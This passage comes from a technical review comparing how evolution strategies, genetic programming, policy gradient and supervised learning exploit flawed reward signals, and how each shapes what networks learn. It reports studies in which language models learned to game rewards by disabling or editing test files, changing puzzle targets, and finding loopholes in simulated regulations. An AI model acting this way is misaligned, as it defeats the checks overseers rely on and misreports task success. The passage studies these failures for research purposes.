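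*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, as the number of copies grows, the update approaches a finite-difference estimate of how the score changes with the parameters. This is compatible with the smoothing argument because the proof uses the same noise for both methods, whereas Lehman and colleagues contrast evolution strategies with finite differences over tiny steps and agree that the two behave alike when the noise is small.

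The set-up used by Qiu and colleagues also affects which exploits appear, because each copy always chose its most likely next piece of text. An exploit that the model would otherwise sample 1% of the time does not appear unless the noise makes it the top choice. With policy gradient, it would appear about once in every 100 samples.

### Supervised gradient learning

In supervised learning, the data supplies the answers, so the model doesn't have to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient pushes up the labelled answer by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives it. When $p$ is 1%, the push is 0.99, 100 times as strong as in the policy gradient example. The push is the same whether the label is right or wrong.

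The model's mistakes depend on the data. Suppose a tenth of the spam in a training set is labeled "not spam". If those errors are random, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving every spam message a 10% chance of being legitimate. If the errors all involve one sender, the model learns to classify that sender's spam as legitimate. It may also learn a shortcut, such as a phrase that happens to occur only in the spam it trained on. But it won't learn to tamper with the scorer during training, because its outputs can't change the labels or the loss calculation. Even a command to delete the answer file would be scored as a wrong answer and never run.

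A model can still learn to tamper from examples of tampering. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave language models arithmetic puzzles along with a test file that the models could edit. The reward depended on passing the test and on basic formatting, but not on whether the model had solved the puzzle. Of eight models trained on this by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The researchers gave the others supervised training before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in 1.2% of them.

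After this supervised training, the models still almost never cheated, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One came to cheat on 96% of puzzles, while another, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed near zero. The examples also influenced how models cheated. The model that reached 96% almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. In another experiment with 2,000 training examples, cheating began earlier when a larger share of the examples showed it. Supervised learning had made the exploit likely enough to be sampled, and reinforcement learning then made it common.

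### When a language model writes the candidates

Random mutation mostly finds exploits that are a few edits away from a working program. A language model can write a complicated exploit in a single step, because it has learned from text about code, tests and their weaknesses. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls some of its reward hacks "particularly ingenious" for this reason. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. Random mutation would have to assemble most of that definition before any of it raised the score.

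Some exploits don't require such knowledge. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. The search found a program that did nothing, and the scorer accepted it without checking whether the amount of data kept exceeded the limit. Random mutation could plausibly have found this exploit too.

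The flaws a language model can exploit also depend on what it has access to. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a model improves the software around an AI agent and can read expected answers, run commands and search the web. It could pass on the answers or look up solutions to the benchmark, so the researchers let it read the test results but not change the scorer. A program evolved from arithmetic instructions can do none of these things, so a flawed scorer may be safe with some sources of candidates but not others.

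Once a language model has found an exploit, selection can spread it much as in ordinary genetic programming. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. Oved and colleagues saw a similar effect in their scheduling task, where a program could score well by leaving out most of the transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used that exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. The 69 programs were all different, so a rule against duplicates would not have stopped the spread.

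### Whether reward becomes the learner's goal

None of these calculations depends on the learner wanting a high score. An evolved program that returns an empty list has no goals. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour and internal processing led to it, which need not include any thought of reward. If an agent gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The agent may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

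One objection is that training selects agents for getting reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Another objection is that some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that such proofs require conditions real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. This agrees with the two-action formula, in which an exploit that never occurs gets no reinforcement. This reasoning doesn't apply to a planner that already has a full description of its world and rewards, because it can work out, without trying an exploit, that the exploit would be rewarded.

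Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and says he hasn't analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. That case is now important because such a model may have learned what rewards and tests are before reinforcement learning begins. A reply quoted in *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the claim fails even for the methods he covers, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns during a task. If training covers many tasks with different sources of reward, it may reinforce finding out what earns reward and then pursuing it.

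Reward hacking can happen even if Turner is right. If an agent presses the button by accident early in training, the reward makes it more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. His argument matters more for exploits that never came up in training. An agent that has only learned to disable one kind of test may ignore a new loophole, while one that pursues reward would look for it.

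How often a model cheats may be a poor guide to which kind of agent it is becoming. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models during training with answers that pass a faulty scorer but fail the real task. Some models cheated less than 5% of the time but scored high on this probe, and 20 steps later they cheated 37% of the time. Others cheated 15% to 30% of the time but scored low on the probe, and they reached only 25%. The high-scoring models had apparently learned something about the faulty scorer before they began acting on it often, although this doesn't show that reward had become their goal.

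## Experiments that give several methods the same objective

The update rules suggest that some methods exploit a flawed score more readily than others, but not by how much. To measure the difference, researchers have given several methods the same starting language model and the same objective, comparing best-of-n, policy gradient methods, evolution strategies and evolutionary prompt search.

### A gold model in place of people

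Measuring how badly a proxy fails requires knowing the true goal, which for language models usually means paying people to judge many responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers replaced these people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those choices. They then raised the proxy's score with best-of-n and with PPO, a common policy gradient method, and measured how the gold score changed.

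Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted a formula to each curve, using the square root of the KL divergence, $d$, as the measure of how far optimisation had gone:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score since the start, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. While $d$ is small, $\alpha$ dominates and the gold score rises. The larger $\beta$ is, the sooner further optimisation starts to lower the gold score, and $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the one for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

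Each formula has a single peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning took a larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the responses and to make them worse.

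That doesn't make it safer, because the two methods increase KL divergence at very different rates. For best-of-n the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 with 1,000 outputs and 10 with 60,000. Reaching 50 would take about $10^{22}$ outputs. In reinforcement learning each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The researchers advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because some changes to a model increase it without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter the model's behaviour.

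When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher gold score before the decline. The size of the language model made little difference to overoptimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. In this experiment, the proxy seems to have mattered more than the learner or the search.

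The design is limited because the gold model isn't a person. The model can't reveal cases where human judges themselves prefer a response that only looks good. Its errors may also correlate with the proxies' errors, in which case optimising a proxy would do more harm than measured.

### How much data the proxy needs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in direct alignment methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. These methods train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

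The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of preference data enters the formulas. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the simplest version, where every response suits every prompt, a method with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ can gain at most

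$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}}$$

on average. The data term comes from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about any others. Nobody can do better than pick the best of those $2M$, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With 600 comparisons, a KL budget above 7.1 can't raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the figure is 13.3. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

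This limit applies to every method that uses the comparisons to choose responses, however it searches. Because the limit comes from the data, it is one of the better arguments that the methods share a problem. But the formula levels off and never goes down, so it explains why the gains stop but not why the gold score later falls.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one allowed. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. But for the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

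The result held for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to responses with high proxy scores. Both methods used the same pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, and neither trained a language model. Real reinforcement learning can make a model produce responses that no such pool contains, so the agreement between the two methods is limited evidence about trained models.

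### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of evolution strategies with reinforcement learning. They used both methods to train the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the response and the shortest correct answer. For the prompt "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the shortest correct answer is "8", so any single character earned the full reward.

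The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, all short questions such as what the capital of France is. Each method generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting four times. The policy gradient method was GRPO, with KL penalties of various strengths. With no penalty or a very small one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but evolution strategies never did, although they had no penalty and earned similar rewards.

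| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

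A reward of 1 means exactly the right length, and 0 means 2,000 characters off, so even 0.919 is about 160 characters off on average. The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows average at most three runs each. Leaving those runs out may be why GRPO appears to have drifted less without a penalty than with one, if they had drifted furthest, but with so much variation the difference could also be chance.

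Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of GRPO's rewards was 15.5 times that of evolution strategies. That figure compares the most variable row for GRPO with the least variable row for evolution strategies. Comparing the least variable row for GRPO with the most variable row for evolution strategies gives a ratio of just under 5, which is still a clear difference.

The finding on hacking rests on few runs. Evolution strategies showed no hacking in 12 runs, four at each of three noise levels. A method that hacked in a fifth of its runs would still show no hacking in 12 runs about 7% of the time. GRPO also stopped hacking once the penalty was large enough, with no visible loss of reward. The practical advantage of evolution strategies in this test was not having to find the right penalty.

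The experiment held the model, prompts, reward and number of responses constant, but GRPO generated text partly at random, whereas the noisy copies of the model in evolution strategies always produced the most likely text at each step. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this randomness gives GRPO more chances to find a symbol that scores well. Their main explanation is that evolution strategies favour solutions that still score well when the model's parameters change slightly. Repeating the experiment with noisy copies that also generate text partly at random would help to separate the two explanations.

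### Low divergence on one task, drift on others

Qiu and colleagues treated a low KL divergence as a sign that the model had kept its other abilities. They measured it on the eight short test questions, so much of the model's behavior went untested. Three later studies tested more of that behavior and came to different conclusions.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver makes a target number from a few given ones, and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Under evolution strategies, the Countdown score was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds. The HellaSwag score kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level, while under GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved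 the model's parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

The study behind *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, with no KL penalty for GRPO. The first task was again Countdown. Afterwards, the researchers measured how much the model's outputs had changed on all four tasks. These are the medians of three runs:

| KL divergence measured on | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
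|---|---|---|
| Countdown (trained) | 0.200 | 0.381 |
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Chemistry | 0.137 | 0.012 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.135 | 0.051 |

Evolution strategies changed the model less on Countdown but 11 times as much on chemistry.

KL divergence on a task measures only changes in the model's outputs on that task's prompts. Suppose one parameter affects only Countdown answers and another affects only chemistry answers. During training on Countdown, GRPO's gradient for the chemistry parameter is zero, so that parameter doesn't change. Evolution strategies add noise to both parameters in every copy of the model. The chemistry noise doesn't affect the score, so the weighted average of the copies moves that parameter in a random direction each round, with no correction from the score. The parameter drifts further from its starting value without changing the KL divergence on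 Countdown.

Real parameters don't divide so neatly, but the total movement closely matches this account. If almost no direction of movement affected the score, a model with $D$ parameters would move about $\alpha\sqrt{TD/N}$ in $T$ rounds with $N$ copies, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With the study's settings, that comes to about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO had moved the model only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth.

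Most of this drift did little visible harm. After all four tasks, evolution strategies had lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The drift also varied a lot between runs. In one GRPO run, training on chemistry produced a divergence of 4.4 on reading comprehension, compared with a median of 0.04.

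Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that large movements cause forgetting. In their experiments, evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO with the same amount of computation. They then reset the small changes to zero, which undid 78% to 93% of all the changes, depending on the model. Accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same, so most of the movement had contributed little or nothing to the task, as the random-walk account predicts.

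On tasks outside the training data, the best method depended on how many attempts the model was allowed. The following table gives the change in average accuracy on five such tasks after training on school-level mathematics problems, calculated from the results Ba and colleagues report. With 32 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

| Model | Evolution strategies, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | Evolution strategies, 32 attempts | GRPO, 32 attempts |
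|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

GRPO did better when the model had one attempt at a question, while evolution strategies did better when it had many attempts and the answers could be checked. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's outputs on fewer kinds of answer, so the first attempt is more often right but further attempts add less. Neither pattern looks like the collapse of old abilities that Abdi and colleagues found.

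Ba and colleagues attribute that earlier result to overfitting to a small training set of 200 examples. That is plausible, but their own study also used different models and training lengths, so it can't show which change mattered. Training length probably mattered, because in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which also used 200 examples per task, evolution strategies clearly reduced performance on earlier tasks with 300 rounds per task, while performance stayed comparatively stable with 100. A random walk continues after the score stops improving, so stopping early should limit the harm.

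The studies also disagree about which method learns the trained task better, partly because reinforcement learning worked better for some teams than for others. On Countdown, with the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, evolution strategies reached 16.8% accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' tests and 15.2% in Abdi and colleagues' tests. The best reinforcement learning result was 14.9% in the first study and 37.6% in the second. Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within three or four points of each other, which is true of their other results but not of this one. The 23-point gap between the two reinforcement learning results is larger than most of the gaps between methods, which is a reason for caution about any single comparison, including the one on short answers.

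None of the three later studies used a flawed scorer, so they don't test whether evolution strategies hack rewards less. Forgetting is also a different kind of failure from the one in Neth's example, where two goods share a budget and the unmeasured good suffers because resources go to the measured one. A model trained with evolution strategies can lose an unmeasured ability even though losing it doesn't improve the model's score.

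### Loopholes in simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. In each, a language model proposes a plan for someone subject to the rules, and a second language model scores the plan. Thirty-two systems are real regulations from which the researchers removed amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds. The prompts asked for a high score but never asked the model to find a loophole.

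Four methods started from the same 30-billion-parameter model and had the same number of attempts. Best-of-n made all its attempts at once. Repeated prompting worked in rounds, and after each round the prompt gained new rules, called patches, that closed the loopholes found so far. Reinforcement learning used the same kind of growing list of patches but also updated the model. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, kept a population and used a language model for crossover and mutation. The main measure was recall, the share of known loopholes that a method found at any point in its search.

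| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning came first on the historical rules, and 91% of its strategies there matched a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods. It was level with EvoPrompt on the synthetic rules and well behind two other methods on the fictional ones. Averaged over all 72 systems, it found 56% of the loopholes, EvoPrompt 55%, best-of-n 53% and repeated prompting 46%. The top three are too close for a general ranking.

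Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations have many interacting weaknesses, which favor a search that keeps adapting, whereas the planted loopholes soon run out. Alternatively, the model's original training data may have described the real loopholes, and reinforcement learning may have drawn out that knowledge better than the other three methods, even though all four had access to it.

Best-of-n had as many attempts as the other methods, but it never saw the patches, so it could waste attempts on loopholes it had already found. The cleanest comparison is between reinforcement learning and repeated prompting, because both saw patches but only reinforcement learning updated the model. Updating added 18 points of recall on the historical rules, 5 on the synthetic and 1 on the fictional. The choice of model mattered nearly as much. With four other models, reinforcement learning found between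 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, less than best-of-n had found with the original model.

Recall also doesn't measure how common an exploit becomes, so a method that finds a loophole once gets the same credit as one that ends up using it in every plan. SocioHack therefore tests how well each method finds flaws and only indirectly how strongly it reinforces them. A language model judged the matches, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

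The researchers also tried to stop reinforcement learning from finding loopholes. They varied the penalties in the scoring rules from zero to 20 times their normal weight. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. The researchers tested changes to the training itself on three of the historical systems, where recall was 70% without any defence. Making the model's word choice less random lowered recall to 57%, mainly by reducing the variety of plans, and a KL penalty had only a marginal effect. When asked to review its own strategies, the model recognised 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

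Patches closed individual loopholes but didn't end the search for new ones. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five systems, the best scores came early in most of them, but the number of loopholes kept growing until the end. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place, so later plans could follow the patch's wording and still defeat its purpose.

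The search method affected how well exploits survived patching. Loopholes found by reinforcement learning took about as many separate patches to close as those found by EvoPrompt. But when the same patches accumulated against both sets over five rounds, the reinforcement learning loopholes lasted much longer. Liu and colleagues found that many of EvoPrompt's apparently independent strategies failed together as patches accumulated. Two methods can therefore find a similar share of the known loopholes but leave a designer with different amounts of repair work.

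### The missing comparison with genetic programming

None of these experiments includes classical genetic programming. EvoPrompt uses a language model to write every candidate, while evolution strategies adjust a single model. Smith and colleagues compared a repair tool based on genetic programming with another repair tool, but neither learns by gradients.

The experiments above give every method the same pretrained model as well as the same scorer. Genetic programming has no pretrained model, so a shared scorer wouldn't be enough for a fair test. One solution would be to replace the language model with a small, untrained network that learns by policy gradient to write programs in the same limited set of instructions that genetic programming uses. Both methods would then get the same flawed scorer and the same number of evaluations, and the researchers would count how many runs of each ended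 in an exploit. Without such a test, the case for treating the two methods alike depends on similar exploits from separate projects, which can't show how often either method produces them.

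## Which solution is learned when several score equally well

Many different solutions can earn the same score, so even a perfectly fair comparison of learning methods doesn't show what each one learns. For example, a program that reverses its input and a program that sorts it score the same on a test of ten descending lists. A method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these programs rather than the other. If this bias comes mainly from how a method searches, genetic programming and gradient descent should learn different solutions from the same score. If it comes mainly from the set of programs or networks being searched, two methods that search the same set should learn similar solutions.

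### Networks found without gradient descent

Some solutions are easier to find by chance than others. Suppose a program consists of 20 bits. One function requires only the first five bits to be right, so $2^{15}$, or 32,768, programs compute it. Another function requires all 20 bits to be right, so only one program computes it. Random sampling would find the simpler function 32,768 times as often.

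The same reasoning applies to networks. Let $P(f)$ be the chance that a network with random parameters computes the function $f$. If $f$ and $g$ both fit the training cases $S$ perfectly, then among random networks that fit those cases,

$$\frac{P(f \mid S)}{P(g \mid S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

Adding training cases that both functions get right doesn't change this ratio. Only a case on which they disagree can separate them.

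In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether gradient descent tends to find the same solutions as random drawing. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then recorded how it labelled 100 other images. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, and a network of this size could produce any of them while fitting the training images perfectly. Only about one labelling in $10^{25}$ has three errors or fewer.

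Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times from different random starting points and counted how often each labelling came up. Drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so they estimated how often random drawing would produce each labelling, using a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide. The same few dozen labellings made up 90% of the total probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for each labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% with gradient descent and 1.61% with random drawing. They conclude that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias.

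They found similar agreement with other networks, datasets and versions of gradient descent. But every task had two classes and at most 100 test images, and the method could only compare labellings common enough to appear in the samples. The optimiser's settings also made small, measurable differences.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew networks at random. Their "guess and check" method picks every parameter at random and repeats until the network classifies every training image correctly. This is practical only with very little data, because a network that labelled images by coin toss would get 32 right about once in 4.3 billion tries. The experiments used between two and 32 training images from two classes. With over 10,000 parameters, the network could have fitted those images and still got all 10,000 test images wrong, but the networks found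 by guess and check did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent.

That result holds only for networks with similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues note that gradient descent would otherwise look much better, because guess and check mostly finds networks that classify the training images correctly but by a small margin. The choice of search therefore still matters, because it affects how low the loss gets. With larger training sets, they used other searches without gradients, such as one that changes a single parameter at a time. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but this doesn't show what guess and check would have found.

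The volume hypothesis, the idea that good solutions take up more of the space, has limits. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the layers get wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, but generalises better as more layers are added.

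*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that randomly drawn networks generalise if a much smaller network could explain the data. The small network fits inside the large one in very many ways, because many of the spare connections can vary without changing the output much. If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$ and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, the error after $n$ training cases is at most roughly $wdWD/n$, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10 and the small one has width 10 and depth 3, $wdWD$ is 300,000, whereas the large network has about nine million parameters. The limit gets looser as $W$ grows, so it gives no reason to expect random drawing to match gradient descent in very wide networks.

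For small networks on ordinary data, then, most of the bias seems to come from the space being searched, and the search method adjusts that bias. Genetic programming and gradient descent usually search different spaces, so they could learn very different solutions even if mutation and gradients added no bias of their own. For example, a short program can reverse a list of any length with one instruction, while a network may need many parameters to do the same.

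### Why random variation favours simple structures

Iain Johnston, Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues made a similar argument about evolution in 2022, proposing that symmetry and simplicity arise partly from how genomes encode shapes. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) summarises their argument that simpler shapes are easier to generate with efficient programs in DNA.

For example, six identical proteins can form a ring if each binds to the next in the same way, so the genome has to encode only one binding site. An irregular cluster might need six different sites. If each site requires ten specific letters of DNA, about one random sequence in a million encodes the ring's site, but only about one in $10^{36}$ encodes all six of the cluster's sites. Mutation therefore produces the ring far sooner. Natural selection can only favour shapes that have already appeared, so the ring may become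 common even if the irregular cluster would work slightly better.

*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* offers another explanation for simple solutions. Physical constraints often follow simple laws, so the best solution may itself be simple. This makes the bias toward easily encoded solutions hard to measure in a finished organism, whose symmetry could come from that bias, from usefulness or from both.

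In genetic programming, a bias towards simple programs can favour the wrong one. Suppose programs are scored only on lists in descending order, so reversing a list scores as well as sorting it. If there are 20 instructions, and reversal takes a particular sequence of two while a general sort takes a particular sequence of eight, random drawing would produce reversal $20^6$, or 64 million, times as often. The ratio would be smaller in evolution, because selection can preserve a half-finished sort that already scores well. But a program that already reverses the lists would not score any higher by evolving into a general sort.

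### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the volume hypothesis, which suggests that the search method matters little. The paper compares networks that produce almost the same image but were found by very different kinds of search.

The evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking favourites from 15 images as parents of the next 15. A small network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with tiny networks and gradually added nodes and connections. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers, replaced its parameters with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce every pixel of the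 skull image.

Drawing the output of each internal node as an image also makes the two networks easy to compare. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the nodes show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in separate and redundant pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation. When they varied one parameter at a time in the evolved skull, one changed the height of the mouth and another produced a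 wink, but in the trained skull, such changes distorted the whole image. They picked examples that showed each network at its best and published the rest.

This comparison shows that identical behaviour doesn't imply identical structure. It can't show that the evolved network generalises better, because the training cases include every pixel of the image. With no new cases to test on, all three gaps are close to zero for both networks. Kumar and colleagues expect the difference in structure to matter when a network has to learn something new or handle situations with little training data. As evidence from larger models, they report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Separate mechanisms for counting different things would explain this, but wrong answers alone can't establish what happens inside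 a model, and GPT-4 didn't make the mistake.

The comparison also doesn't isolate evolution as the cause. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already run Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with a fixed target. They selected images by how closely they resembled one that Picbreeder users had already bred, rather than by what people liked. They did 20 runs for each target, with 150 networks per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

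| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | |

The original skull took 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 in total, while each failed attempt to reproduce it went through 4.5 million. This is partly because matching a particular image is harder than finding any image that somebody likes. But that doesn't explain why the successful runs produced networks with up to five times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute the extra connections to the score, which rewards small fixes that make the image look more like the target. The skull's early ancestors looked like a crescent and a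 dish, so selecting for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them.

The underlying reason, according to *On the benefits of divergent search for evolved representations*, is that an individual's current fitness doesn't reflect what its representation could become. The same is true of a training loss. Kumar and colleagues accept that the lack of a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, and that evolution towards a fixed target probably produces fractured networks too. Since almost every learner used in practice has a fixed target, the skull example is weak evidence on whether ordinary genetic programming would learn better structures than gradient descent.

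Later experiments weaken the contrast further:

- *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the images. Changing single parameters in its skull network had smoother effects than in the gradient-trained skull, but none corresponded neatly to a feature such as the mouth.
- Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and trained the other parameters by gradient descent. Some nodes then became symmetric, although this depended on the training settings. Part of the difference therefore came from the architecture.
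- Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty to gradient descent for internal patterns that a second, small network can't easily compress. Some of the resulting butterfly networks were visibly more regular, but the results varied with the random starting point.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested their penalty on a task where generalisation can be measured. They trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. In a typical run without the penalty, the network solved the training problems within 1,000 steps but got almost none of the others right for tens of thousands more. Its accuracy on the others then rose to 99%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Training accuracy was close to perfect throughout the delay, so it couldn't distinguish a network that had memorised the training problems from one that could divide.

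With weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, the median run took 98,000 steps to generalise. Adding the most effective version of the new penalty cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same version cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs never generalised, and another version failed in seven of eight runs. The step counts leave out the work of training the second network. Still, the objective on the training problems and the basic search were the same, and an added preference for regular structure changed how soon the network found the general solution.

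### Shortcuts

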